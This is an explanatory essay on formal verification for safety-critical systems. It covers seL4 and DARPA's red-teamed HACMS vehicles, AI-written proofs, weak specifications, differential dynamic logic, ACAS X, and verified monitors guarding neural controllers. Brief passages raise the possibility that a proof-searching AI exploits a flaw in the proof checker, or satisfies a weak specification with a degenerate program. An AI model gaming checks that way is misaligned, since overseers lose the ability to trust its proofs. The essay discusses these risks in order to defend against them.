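Fisher and colleagues report that the seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and nine on the tools and methods they needed. The last two figures add up to the 20 person-years that people often quote. Keeping the proof up to date also takes a lot of work. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the original development contained about 200,000 lines of proof, and re-verifying the kernel after the team added one feature took about another person-year. The essay also cites evidence that the size of a proof grows with the square of the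 size of the statement it proves.

### HACMS: verified software under attack

HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested whether such software could protect real vehicles from hackers. It paired open research vehicles with restricted ones, so that researchers could develop their tools on the open vehicles and specialists could apply them to the restricted ones. The vehicles included cars, but Fisher and colleagues describe in most detail a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

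A "Red Team" of professional attackers first had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documentation and their source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator's commands, crash the operator's computer and fly the aircraft themselves.

The researchers then worked in three phases of 18 months. In the first, they gave the quadcopter a new processor and a new operating system, and rewrote much of its software, including the flight control and radio code, in Ivory, a language designed to produce C code without memory errors. They used contracts to connect properties of the components to properties of the whole system. The result had about 80,000 lines of "high-assurance" code, and the team proved three things about it:

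- The software is memory-safe.
- It discards every message that is malformed or not authenticated.
- Every valid message that reaches the aircraft eventually reaches the motor controller.

The Red Team had another six weeks, again with all the source code, but failed to break in by radio. This is weaker evidence for formal verification than it may seem, because the original quadcopter had no security at all, and ordinary authentication would probably have stopped the first attack too.

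The second phase was a harder test. The quadcopter now had separate computers for flying and for its mission, and the mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions. One held the verified code for communicating with the ground. The other held Linux and an unverified camera application, since real manufacturers can rarely replace all their software. Boeing configured the helicopter similarly. This time, the attackers also received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. After six weeks, they had neither broken out of the partition nor disrupted the vehicles. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the camera application, but everything needed for flight kept working. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

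In the third phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, which overrides other software to keep the helicopter inside a permitted area. Neither malware loaded by a rogue maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled on a camera could make the helicopter leave.

The researchers left a great deal unverified. They assumed the hardware was correct, deliberately left Linux and the camera application unverified, and accepted that an enemy could jam the radio. Much of the high-assurance code was memory-safe but, unlike seL4, not fully proved correct. Fisher and colleagues also describe no proof about how the aircraft move, such as a proof that the control laws keep them stable in wind. The Red Team's failure is only a test result, although the testers were skilled and knew the whole design.

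Fisher and colleagues learned to verify only the code on which the rest depends. They also learned to write the code and its proof together, because verifying existing software was much harder.

### AI-written proofs

AI has since made it practical to verify existing software on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to try to make it fail. Claude turned the expected outcome of these tests into formal properties and proved that they hold for every input up to a set size, not just the inputs tested.

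EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes theorems about 239 test programs. They state that each program, given any input under 64 megabytes, exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The theorems apply to compiled RISC-V code in single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux. They don't cover functions that the test programs never call, and code that never crashes can still give a wrong answer. For example, an image decoder in a car could satisfy its theorem and still pass a distorted picture to the neural network.

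Claude completed the proofs in a few weeks. They are 180 million lines long (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), about 900 times the length of the original seL4 proofs. That ratio somewhat overstates the achievement, since proofs about individual machine instructions are long and "does not crash" is a much weaker property than functional correctness. But the proofs also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed, and Claude patched them before completing the proofs. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина, mentions one in an image decoder that appears only with an input of around 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, conditions that a fuzz test is unlikely to produce.

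Other projects have proved stronger properties. The Tom's Hardware article *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a proof that the compiled encryption code in the messaging app Signal matches its specification. AI agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million to connect it to the processor's instructions. They referred about 1 per cent of the code to people for review.

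*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes the verification of xv6, a small operating system that is closer to the software a vehicle needs. The proof covers the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't rely on the compiler. It also covers eight processor cores running at once, with interrupts and devices that write directly to memory. AI agents helped write the proofs, but people designed the overall approach, and their prompts were about three times as long as the paper. People didn't need to inspect the proofs, because Rocq checked them. The theorem covers only safety properties, such as that the kernel never crashes. It doesn't guarantee that every program keeps making progress, or that one program can't learn another's secrets. A car that relied on this kernel would also need a proof that the brake controller gets its turn to run, and something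 like seL4's isolation theorems.

The proof checker removes the need to trust the AI, as in ARIA's original gatekeeper plan. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that he would even choose AI-written code with a proof over handwritten code with its usual bugs.

### ARIA's call for verified cyber-defence

In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million to find out whether AI could make verified software practical for defending against cyberattacks. It planned to fund three to six teams, typically of two to four people, with about £2.5 to £3.5 million each, and expected them to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week sprint. A team has six weeks to build and verify a component, whereas the seL4 team needed years. Attackers can watch the work throughout and then have a week to break the result.

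ARIA suggests verifying the part of an SSH server that handles connections from users who haven't logged in. SSH is the standard way to log in to a computer remotely, and a bug in that part can give an attacker control of millions of machines. ARIA also wants teams to verify proof checkers themselves, since an AI that keeps searching for proofs may find a flaw in the checker that lets it "prove" something false.

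ARIA pays for attackers even though the components come with proofs, because the specification may be incomplete, the designers may have overlooked a way in, or part of the trusted base may fail in practice. It also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs. The call doesn't cover attacks that begin with a deceived employee or a compromised supplier. ARIA estimates that attacks on software alone account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks.

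### Checking the specification

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recalls that when proofs took years, people could assume the theorem proved about a "formally verified" system was worthwhile, because researchers had staked their reputations on it and others had reviewed it and built on it. AI now produces far more proofs than that community can review. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved and everything they have trusted.

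A weak specification can look convincing even to experts. Lahiri describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote in Dafny for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It requires that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include the common elements.

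The speed limiter has the same weakness if its postcondition is only "the result is between 0 and 3,000". A routine that always returns 3,000 satisfies this postcondition, and so does the original routine when it overflows and commands the car to stop. An AI system that searches for any program with a valid proof could return either. If the AI also writes the precondition, it might choose one that is never true, such as "v is below 0 and above 3,000". Every postcondition then follows, and the proof checker will accept the proof.

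Lahiri recommends testing the specification before anyone writes the code. A good specification should accept correct examples and reject the same examples with altered outputs. If v is 1,000 and r is 200, for instance, the result should be 1,200. The weak postcondition also accepts 1,300, which exposes the problem. In Lahiri's earlier work, an automated version of this check found the error in the common-elements specification and several labelling mistakes that human reviewers had missed.

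These checks need correct examples, and only the user knows what the program is meant to do. The tool TiCoder looks for inputs on which plausible programs disagree and asks the user to judge the proposed answers. For the speed limiter, it might ask whether the car should speed up to 3,000 or stay at 2,900 when the setting is 2,900 and the network requests 500 more. In a study with 15 professional developers, such questions raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. The study used short benchmark problems, and its questions were about what a program should return. Whether 3,000 is a safe limit depends on the brakes, the road and the distance to the car ahead, none of which appears in the code.

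## Proving that a controlled machine stays in safe states

To prove that a speed limit is safe, engineers have to include the car's motion in the same proof as its software. The crosswind car's model represented motion simply, as a position that changed once per step. A real car keeps moving between decisions, so it can hit a wall halfway through a step.

A hybrid system is a mathematical model that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. Each software decision instantly changes some values, such as a motor command. The machine then moves according to differential equations until the software makes its next decision.

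### Differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems. A model in dL looks like a short program. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, build theirs from seven constructs:

| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | Give x the value of e |
| x := ∗ | Give x any value at all |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true |
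| a; b | Run a, then b |
| a ∪ b | Run either a or b |
| a∗ | Repeat a any number of times, including none |
| x′ = e & Q | Let x change at the rate e, for any length of time, while Q stays true |

A prime here marks a rate of change, unlike in the crosswind equations, where it marks the next value. Several of the constructs do not specify details such as which value x takes or how long the motion lasts, so a safety proof has to cover every possibility.

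If α is such a program, the formula [α] safe means that "safe" is true after every possible run of α. Most safety theorems in dL have the form

precondition → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe

The theorem means that if the precondition is true at the start, the machine stays safe however many times control and motion alternate. A run can end after any number of rounds and at any moment of the motion, so safety after every run means safety at all times, which is an infinite-horizon guarantee. A related formula, ⟨α⟩ goal, means that at least one run reaches the goal.

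KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for dL. It breaks a theorem into smaller ones until only questions about real-number arithmetic remain. An algorithm can always settle these in principle, though sometimes very slowly. KeYmaera X can pass them to outside software such as the Wolfram Engine, which then becomes part of the trusted base. As Fulton and Platzer point out in *Safe AI for CPS*, no algorithm can settle every safety theorem in dL, so somebody usually has to supply the key ideas, above all the invariants.

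### A robot in a corridor

Bohrer and colleagues' main example is a small robot that drives along a corridor towards an obstacle. Its distance from the obstacle is d, its speed is v, and its maximum speed is V. At most ε seconds pass between decisions, and t is the time since the last one. The model is:

ctrl: (drive ∪ stop); t := 0

drive: ?d ≥ εV; v := ∗; ?0 ≤ v ≤ V

stop: v := 0

plant: d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε

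The robot may always stop, but it may drive only if d is at least εV, the greatest distance it can cover before its next decision. It can then choose any speed up to V. The theorem is that if d, V and ε are all at least 0 at the start, d never falls below 0, so the robot never drives into the obstacle.

The proof is by induction on the number of rounds. Suppose d ≥ 0 when a round begins. We need to show that d stays at or above 0 throughout the motion that follows, which takes a stronger condition that is true while the robot moves:

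d ≥ v(ε − t)

The right-hand side is the distance the robot could cover before its next decision. At the moment of decision t is 0, so the condition is d ≥ vε. If the robot has chosen to drive, this is true because d ≥ εV and v ≤ V. If it has chosen to stop, v is 0 and the condition is d ≥ 0. As the robot moves, d and v(ε − t) both shrink at the rate v, so the condition stays true. Since t never exceeds ε, the right-hand side is never negative, and neither is d. The next round therefore also begins with d ≥ 0.

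This argument relies on comparing rates of change, so it doesn't require solving the differential equation. The advantage is small for a robot moving at constant speed, but many realistic equations have no solution that can be written as a formula.

Bohrer and colleagues' real robot has a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and takes up to 0.22 seconds per decision, so the threshold is 5.5 centimetres. This rule is stricter than necessary. At 5 centimetres from the obstacle, it forbids driving altogether, but the robot could safely drive at 20 centimetres per second. It would travel only 4.4 centimetres before its next decision. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a similar example in which the controller chooses a speed and then tests whether it is safe. Such a rule would let the robot move closer to the obstacle at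 a lower speed.

The theorem depends on ε as much as on the code. If the computer once took 0.3 seconds to decide, a robot that started 5.5 centimetres from the obstacle at full speed would travel 7.5 centimetres and hit it. The model doesn't include this case, because motion in the model always ends by the time t reaches ε.

### Adding brakes

In the model, the robot stops instantly, but the real robot needs about 2.5 centimetres to stop from full speed. Bohrer and colleagues build this margin into the distance reading, which is reasonable for a slow robot with good brakes, but a model of a car has to include the braking.

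A machine moving at speed v that brakes at a constant rate B takes v/B seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2B). To stop from 25 centimetres per second in 2.5 centimetres, the robot has to brake at 125 centimetres per second squared.

The condition d ≥ 0 is no longer enough at the start of a round, because a robot that is 1 centimetre from the obstacle and moving at full speed can't avoid it. The invariant becomes d ≥ v²/2B, meaning that the robot still has room to stop. To keep driving at speed v until the next decision, it needs

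d ≥ εv + v²/2B

At full speed this is 5.5 + 2.5 = 8 centimetres. The proof works as before. While the robot brakes, d and v²/2B both shrink at the rate v, so the room to spare stays the same until the robot stops. The precondition also has to change, because no controller can stop a robot in time if it starts too close and too fast.

Fulton and Platzer's car can also accelerate, at a rate A, and a disturbance can add up to D to its acceleration at any time. The car may accelerate only if its distance from the obstacle is more than

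vε + (A + D)ε²/2 + (v + (A + D)ε)²/2(B − D)

The first two terms are the distance the machine covers before its next decision, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop, from a higher speed and with weaker braking. With no disturbance, a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the speed limiter's maximum, with A = 2, B = 6 and a decision every 0.1 seconds, needs 79 metres, of which 4 are due to the delay. If D is 1, for example because the road may slope downhill, the car needs 95 metres.

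The proof covers every disturbance up to D, however unlikely. Fulton and Platzer argue against leaving out a disturbance that occurs only 5 per cent of the time, because it may still occur at some point on a long drive.

When the obstacle is another car, it has a stopping distance too. Prebet and colleagues compare where the two cars would stop if the front car braked as hard as it could and the rear car braked only at its guaranteed minimum rate. If both are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the rear car at 5, the front car needs 56 metres to stop and the rear car needs 90. The gap must be at least 34 metres plus the length of a car, before any allowance for reaction time. Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that, when the gap includes that allowance, the cars never collide, however long the trip.

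### One proof for many controllers

The corridor proof uses only the fact that v is between 0 and V when d is at least εV, and 0 otherwise. It therefore applies to any controller that obeys these limits, whether it drives at top speed whenever allowed, slows down to save its battery, or is a neural network. A set of control actions proved safe in each state is called a control envelope, and the controller may choose any action within it.

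An envelope of allowed actions separates safety from performance. The envelope for adaptive cruise control in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) always allows full braking and allows any other acceleration that passes a test. A car that always braked would be safe but useless. A network can learn when to brake gently, how to save energy and how not to fall too far behind, and engineers can prove that the car won't crash without formalizing any of these aims. They do have to ensure that the network stays inside the envelope, either by proving it in advance or by using a runtime monitor, as on Bohrer and colleagues' robot.

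A wider envelope lets a network learn more. Under the corridor rule, a network that had learned to approach an obstacle slowly and stop 2 centimetres away would always have to stop early, even though its plan was safe.

An envelope must also always allow at least one action. In dL, a failed test ends the run, and a safety theorem covers only the runs that pass their tests. If "drive" were the robot's only option, the model would have no runs from 5 centimetres away. The theorem would then be trivially true there, just as it would be under a precondition that is never true, and would establish nothing about the robot. The option to stop avoids this problem because it has no test.

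Envelopes also help with software that is too complicated to model in full. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) studies the part of Autoware, an open-source self-driving platform, that steers a car along a planned path. The real controller filters its measurements and uses past values to set the acceleration. Ishii's model instead allows any steering curve and acceleration that pass certain tests. It also expresses the target's position relative to the car, which removes the sines and cosines that KeYmaera X handles poorly.

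Ishii proved that a car within this envelope passes close to its target at about the right speed, then checked recordings of simulated drives to see whether Autoware stayed within the envelope. In these drives, the car came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its targets and within about 0.8 metres per second of the right speed. The theorem applies to the model, and the recordings are only test evidence that the model also describes Autoware.

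### Reachability analysis

Finding an invariant takes insight. Reachability tools such as CORA, which runs in MATLAB, and JuliaReach, written in the language Julia, don't need one. They calculate where the machine could go. Suppose that the robot starts 72 to 78 centimetres from the obstacle and that its controller chooses speeds between 20 and 25 centimetres per second. A tool would proceed roughly as follows:

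1. Enclose all the starting states in a simple shape, here the interval from 72 to 78.
2. Find every command the controller could give in those states, here 20 to 25.
3. Enclose every state the robot could pass through before the next decision. After 0.22 seconds, it is between 66.5 and 73.6 centimetres away.
4. Check that none of these states is unsafe, then repeat from the new interval.

After ten rounds the interval runs from 17 to 34 centimetres, nearly three times as wide as at the start. This growth reflects real uncertainty about the speed. With several variables, the approximation also adds artificial growth. The true set of states may be curved, and the tool has to enclose it in a box or another simple shape that also contains states the machine can't reach. The next round starts from those states as well. If the shape eventually touches the obstacle, the result doesn't show whether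 the machine is unsafe or the approximation is too coarse. Engineers can split the starting set into smaller pieces, but this takes more computing time.

If the shape enclosing the machine's possible states ever fits inside one that the tool has already checked, the machine can't reach any new states, and the guarantee has no time limit. Approximation errors often prevent this. Teuber and colleagues found that the leading tools for analysing a neural network together with the physical system it controls could not guarantee safety for unlimited time in their case studies. They write that the time limits are usually seconds rather than minutes or hours.

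Reachability tools also usually require numerical values for parameters that dL can leave as symbols. The corridor theorem holds for every V and ε, so a faster robot only needs a new threshold, whereas a reachability tool would have to repeat its calculation.

### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

A barrier certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state and separates the safe states from the unsafe ones. In its simplest form, it has to meet three conditions:

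- It is zero or negative in every starting state.
- It is positive in every unsafe state.
- It never increases as the machine moves.

The machine then can't reach an unsafe state, because the number would have to rise above zero on the way. This holds for any length of time, and proving it doesn't require calculating the machine's path.

For the braking robot, v²/2B − d is a barrier certificate. It is positive whenever d is negative, and it stays constant while the robot brakes. It rises while the robot drives at a steady speed, so the full proof also has to show that the robot starts braking before its value exceeds zero. The allowance of εv in the driving rule ensures this.

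A Lyapunov function can also prove safety for an undisturbed system. If its value is below some level at every starting state and above that level at every unsafe state, the system can't reach an unsafe state, because the value only falls. A barrier certificate doesn't require the system to settle, so it suits a robot that patrols a building continuously.

Engineers can look for such a function automatically by choosing a general form, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and letting an optimiser search for coefficients that meet the conditions. They can also train a neural network to be the function. They train it on sampled states until it meets the conditions there, and a separate checker then searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails. If the checker finds one, they add that state to the training data and train again. The guarantee comes only from the checker's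 proof that no such state exists in the region.

The checking is the hard part. According to Teuber and colleagues, as of 2024 nobody had scaled it beyond simple linear controllers for machines that move in continuous time, because it involves nonlinear conditions, which few tools for verifying neural networks could handle.

### AI-written proofs about motion

The main drawback of dL has been the expert labour it takes, and AI is reducing that. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5 write proof scripts for KeYmaera X. When a script failed, the model summarised what had gone wrong and tried again. They tested it on five difficult problems, including a train with air brakes and the cooling of a nuclear plant. The cooling problem had taken a human expert three days. GPT-5 solved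 all five, each within eight runs and $24 of model calls, while KeYmaera X's own automation solved none. GPT-5 solved only two when it received a full record of its failures instead of a summary.

In one problem, a forest department must keep predator and prey populations above a minimum, and can only add animals. GPT-5's proof uses an equilibrium at which births and deaths balance. If the department tops up both populations to that point, they stay there for as long as necessary. In a 2025 competition for automatic tools, a benchmark with the same kind of equations required predictions over only 3.64 units of time.

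Kabra and colleagues also had GPT-5 construct the envelope itself, and it succeeded on four of the five problems. The sample is small and the researchers chose the problems, but KeYmaera X checked every proof.

### The ACAS X collision avoidance system

In the 2010s, the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace the system that warns pilots of large aircraft about possible collisions. ACAS X gives advice only about vertical speed, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It chooses among 16 advisories using a large table that has a score for each advisory in each situation. Instead of writing rules, its designers used an optimiser to compute the scores, with a heavy penalty for near collisions and a light one for disturbing the pilot. The resulting table is as hard to interpret as a neural network.

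The table divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many to put into a theorem prover. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore left the table out of their proof in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They proved in which situations each advisory is safe, then compared the results with the table's advice. The proof doesn't need to change when the designers issue a new table.

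An encounter counts as a near collision if the other aircraft, the "intruder", comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These limits form a region shaped like a hockey puck around the pilot's own aircraft. In the model, both aircraft fly straight at constant horizontal speed, and the intruder's vertical speed is also constant. The pilot starts to follow an advisory within a fixed delay, typically 5 seconds, and accelerates vertically at no less than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed.

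For a climb advisory, the worst case is the lowest path that still complies. On this path, the aircraft's height follows a parabola while its climb rate increases, then a straight line. Every other permitted path is higher, so the advisory is safe if the intruder stays below or beside the puck all along the lowest one. An aircraft in level flight that starts to climb at 1,500 feet per minute takes about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. With a 5-second delay, it takes more than 10 seconds, and the model also allows the pilot to drift towards the intruder during the delay.

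The theorem has the same form as the corridor robot's. In each round, ACAS X either keeps its current advisory or chooses a new one that passes the safety test, the pilot chooses any acceleration that complies with it, and the aircraft move. Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera, the forerunner of KeYmaera X, that no near collision can occur if the encounter starts in a safe situation and every new advisory passes the test. They wrote two versions of the test and proved them equivalent. One refers to all future times and makes the proof easier, while the other is a list of cases that a computer can check quickly.

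The first comparison of the test with the table covered 4,461,600 head-on encounters, with pilots assumed to respond at once. The table's advisory failed the test in about 1 per cent of them. In 11,524 of these failures no advisory could have helped, but in the other 32,782 a different advisory would have been provably safe.

Some advisories created a danger that hadn't existed. In one encounter, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. The intruder is 600 feet higher, descending at 25 feet per second, and they will pass each other in 20 seconds. If neither pilot does anything, the climbing aircraft passes 560 feet above the intruder. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys, the aircraft levels off after gaining another 68 feet, and the intruder passes only 32 feet above it.

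A follow-up, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), checked nearly all the points in a newer table, about 649 billion. If pilots took 3 seconds to respond, the table gave an advisory that failed the test at 2.3 per cent of these points, even though a provably safe one was available. If pilots responded at once, the figure was 2.4 per cent, and the failures included another harmful "do not climb" advisory. Inspection of the table showed that this advisory resulted largely from inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers then set out to improve.

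Many of the 15 billion failures are less serious than they look, because the test assumes that the pilot follows an advisory forever, while ACAS X can change its advice every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) presents a test that allows for one later correction. Between 32 million and 899 million failures remained, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to react. Some of these may also be harmless, because the proof shows only that an advisory is safe if it passes the test.

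None of this proves that ACAS X is safe. The comparison covers the points in the table but not the values that ACAS X interpolates between them, and it assumes perfect knowledge of where both aircraft are. Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. The proof was also not the only way to find the faults, as the ACAS X team had independently discovered the first "do not climb" problem in simulations.

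Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers how to build the safety test into ACAS X. The optimiser could penalise advisories that fail it, or ACAS X could lower their scores during flight. Neither method would rule out an unsafe advisory unless the penalty was large enough. The strongest guarantee came from checking each advisory just before the pilot receives it and replacing any that fails with one that passes.

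## Guarding an unverified controller with a verified monitor and fallback

If a verified check stands between the ACAS X table and the pilot, errors in the table no longer affect the safety proof. Engineers could replace the table with a neural network, or even random numbers, and the pilot would still receive safe advice whenever safe advice existed, though the advice might be annoying.

The same approach works for any machine W(S(N)). The earlier rule for combining proofs needed a specification ψ for the network. If the software S lets only safe actions through, engineers can prove Φ(W(S(f))) for every function f, so they don't need to prove anything about N. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, and the guard controls which ones reach the brakes or motors.

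### One cycle of the corridor robot

VeriPhy, the tool chain built by Bohrer and colleagues, generates such a guard from a dL model and its safety proof. They call the result a sandbox. For the corridor robot, V is 25 centimetres per second and ε is 0.22 seconds, so the threshold εV is 5.5 centimetres. Once the sandbox has checked that the theorem's precondition is true, it repeats this cycle:

1. Read the distance d to the obstacle.
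2. Ask the unverified controller for a new speed.
3. Check the proposal. It passes if d ≥ εV and the new speed is between 0 and V, or if the new speed is 0.
4. If the proposal fails, replace it with the fallback action, which is to stop.
5. Send the resulting speed to the motors.
6. Read the sensors again.
7. Check that the world behaved as modelled.

At 40 centimetres from the obstacle, the monitor accepts a proposed speed of 25 centimetres per second but rejects one of 30. It would also reject a proposal to reverse away from the obstacle, because the model doesn't include reversing and the proof doesn't cover whatever is behind the robot.

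The controller must still meet two requirements, neither of which concerns the quality of its decisions. It must not overwrite the sandbox's memory, which a kernel such as seL4 can guarantee. It must also answer within the limit ε, because the sandbox waits for each proposal. One solution is a deadline after which the fallback acts without waiting.

### Deriving the check from the proof

The monitor has to reject an unsafe action while the machine is still inside the invariant, because once the machine has left it, the proof no longer guarantees that the fallback will help. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) reject two obvious candidates for what the monitor should check. One is the safety condition itself, here d ≥ 0, but by the time it fails the robot has hit the obstacle. The other is the invariant, which fails only once the machine is outside it. In the corridor model the invariant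 is also d ≥ 0, so a robot that is 3 centimetres from the obstacle and moving at full speed satisfies it, even though the robot will crash in 0.12 seconds, possibly before its next decision.

Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, derives the check automatically from the verified model. The safety proof already covers every action that the model allows, so the monitor only has to determine whether the model allows this one. In dL, that means asking whether at least one run of the control program leads from the state before the decision to the state after it. If d⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ are the values after the decision, the question is whether this formula is true:

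⟨ctrl⟩ (d = d⁺ and v = v⁺ and t = t⁺ and t ≤ ε)

The condition t ≤ ε comes from the plant, and ensures that the motion can begin. Answering the question directly would mean searching through possible runs, which is too slow for a robot. ModelPlex therefore uses the proof rules of dL to remove the program from the formula, one construct at a time:

- The choice "drive ∪ stop" has a suitable run if either option has one, so it becomes an "or".
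- The test ?d ≥ εV becomes the condition d ≥ εV.
- The assignment v := ∗ can produce any speed, including v⁺, so the test that follows it becomes 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V.
- The assignments v := 0 and t := 0 become v⁺ = 0 and t⁺ = 0.

The result is

((d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0) and t⁺ = 0 and d⁺ = d

together with the assumptions that ε and V are not negative. The condition d⁺ = d stops a controller from passing the check by altering the recorded distance. All the hard reasoning happens in KeYmaera X beforehand, and the robot only has to compare a few numbers.

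Each step is a proof step, so ModelPlex also produces a proof that the final formula implies the original one. The reverse need not be true. Fulton and Platzer note in *Safe AI for CPS* that some steps may replace a condition with a stricter one, which makes the monitor raise false alarms, though any action that passes is still safe. When they apply the method to their car with a disturbance, the monitor's condition for accelerating contains the stopping-distance formula from the model.

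### Three lemmas and a theorem

Bohrer and colleagues prove the sandbox safe using three lemmas:

- **Monitor:** if an action passes the monitor, the verified control model allows it.
- **Plant monitor:** if the action passed the monitor and the next sensor readings pass the plant monitor, the invariant holds.
- **Fallback:** if the invariant holds, the fallback action passes the monitor.

The sandbox theorem is that every run of the sandbox is safe if the precondition is true at the start. The proof is again by induction over cycles. Suppose the invariant holds at the start of a cycle. Either the controller's proposal passes the monitor or the sandbox uses the fallback, which passes by the fallback lemma, so the model allows the action that reaches the motors. If the readings then pass the plant monitor, the invariant holds at the start of the next cycle, and the invariant implies safety.

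This argument does not depend on the network, because the dL version of the sandbox models the controller's proposal as v⁺ := ∗, which can be any speed.

### When the plant check fails

After the robot has moved, the plant monitor checks two conditions on the new readings:

t⁺ ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

The second is the condition that the corridor proof showed to be true throughout the motion. It is much looser than the equation of motion. If the robot starts 40 centimetres from the obstacle and drives at full speed for 0.2 seconds, the equation predicts a distance of exactly 35 centimetres. A real sensor might read 34 or 36, so a monitor that required exactly 35 would raise alarms constantly. The condition from the proof requires only 0.5 centimetres, so a reading of 34 passes. A reading of 20 would mean that the obstacle had moved or the sensor was wrong, but it would also pass, because the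 robot can still stop in time if the model holds from then on.

The guarantee survives a failed action check, because the fallback takes over, but not a failed plant check. In the sandbox program the plant check is a dL test, and the theorem covers only runs that pass their tests. The fallback may also be physically unsafe after a failed plant check, because its lemma assumes the invariant, which may not hold, and the model may no longer describe the motion. For example, stopping is safe in the model because the obstacle stands still, but it won't prevent a collision with a trolley rolling towards the robot. The sandbox therefore reports a violation and hands control to best-effort recovery code, which has no safety proof.

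This alarm can also come too late. If a cycle lasts the full 0.22 seconds, the second condition becomes d⁺ ≥ 0, so it fails only when the sensor already shows a collision. Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor, which checks before each action whether the machine would stay safe if its motion departed from the model by up to a stated amount. If the motors may run 2 centimetres per second faster than commanded, a robot commanded to move at full speed from 5.6 centimetres away could travel 5.94 centimetres before its next decision. The ordinary check would allow that command, but the prediction monitor would make the robot stop.

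No monitor can guarantee safety if the real machine may deviate from the model without limit, so someone has to choose a bound on the deviation. Mitsch and Platzer suggest treating frequent violations as a sign that the model needs revising.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers guarded untrusted controllers long before they worried about neural networks. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that Simplex was originally meant for testing complicated new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while it was running. In Simplex, engineers call the unverified controller the high-performance controller, the fallback the safe controller, and the monitor the decision module. Simplex usually leaves the safe controller in charge until the machine has recovered, whereas the VeriPhy sandbox replaces one action at a time.

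The decision module relies on the safe controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which that controller is guaranteed to bring the machine back to normal. The module can leave the high-performance controller in charge as long as the machine will still be in this region at the next chance to switch. If engineers overestimate the region, the module may switch too late, while underestimating it makes the safe controller keep taking over unnecessarily.

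*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual trade-off. Engineers can calculate one fixed safe region in advance, often an ellipsoid, which is quick to check but may leave out many recoverable states. The machine can instead run a reachability analysis as it moves. This permits more of those states because it considers only the present situation, but it may not finish before the next decision is due.

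They compromise by certifying many smaller regions in advance, each for a limited range of conditions, and assembling the relevant ones while the machine runs. The decision module can also choose among several safe controllers. They tested this on a wheeled robot following a path, with a high-performance controller trained to imitate examples. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between decisions. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults. So the check can take very little computation, although the certification it relies on is demanding.

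*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) mentions a distributed version of Simplex for groups of machines. Each machine runs its own guard, and the group's safety follows from how the guards' local guarantees interact. This is the contract method again, so the safety proof must again avoid circular assumptions.

### Shields and learning by trial and error

A neural network often ranks several actions. Suppose a network in a car gives "accelerate" a probability of 60 per cent, "hold speed" 30 per cent and "brake" 10 per cent. If accelerating is unsafe, a sandbox whose fallback is braking will brake, even when holding speed would be safe. A shield removes the unsafe actions and picks the most probable of the rest, so in that case the car would hold its speed.

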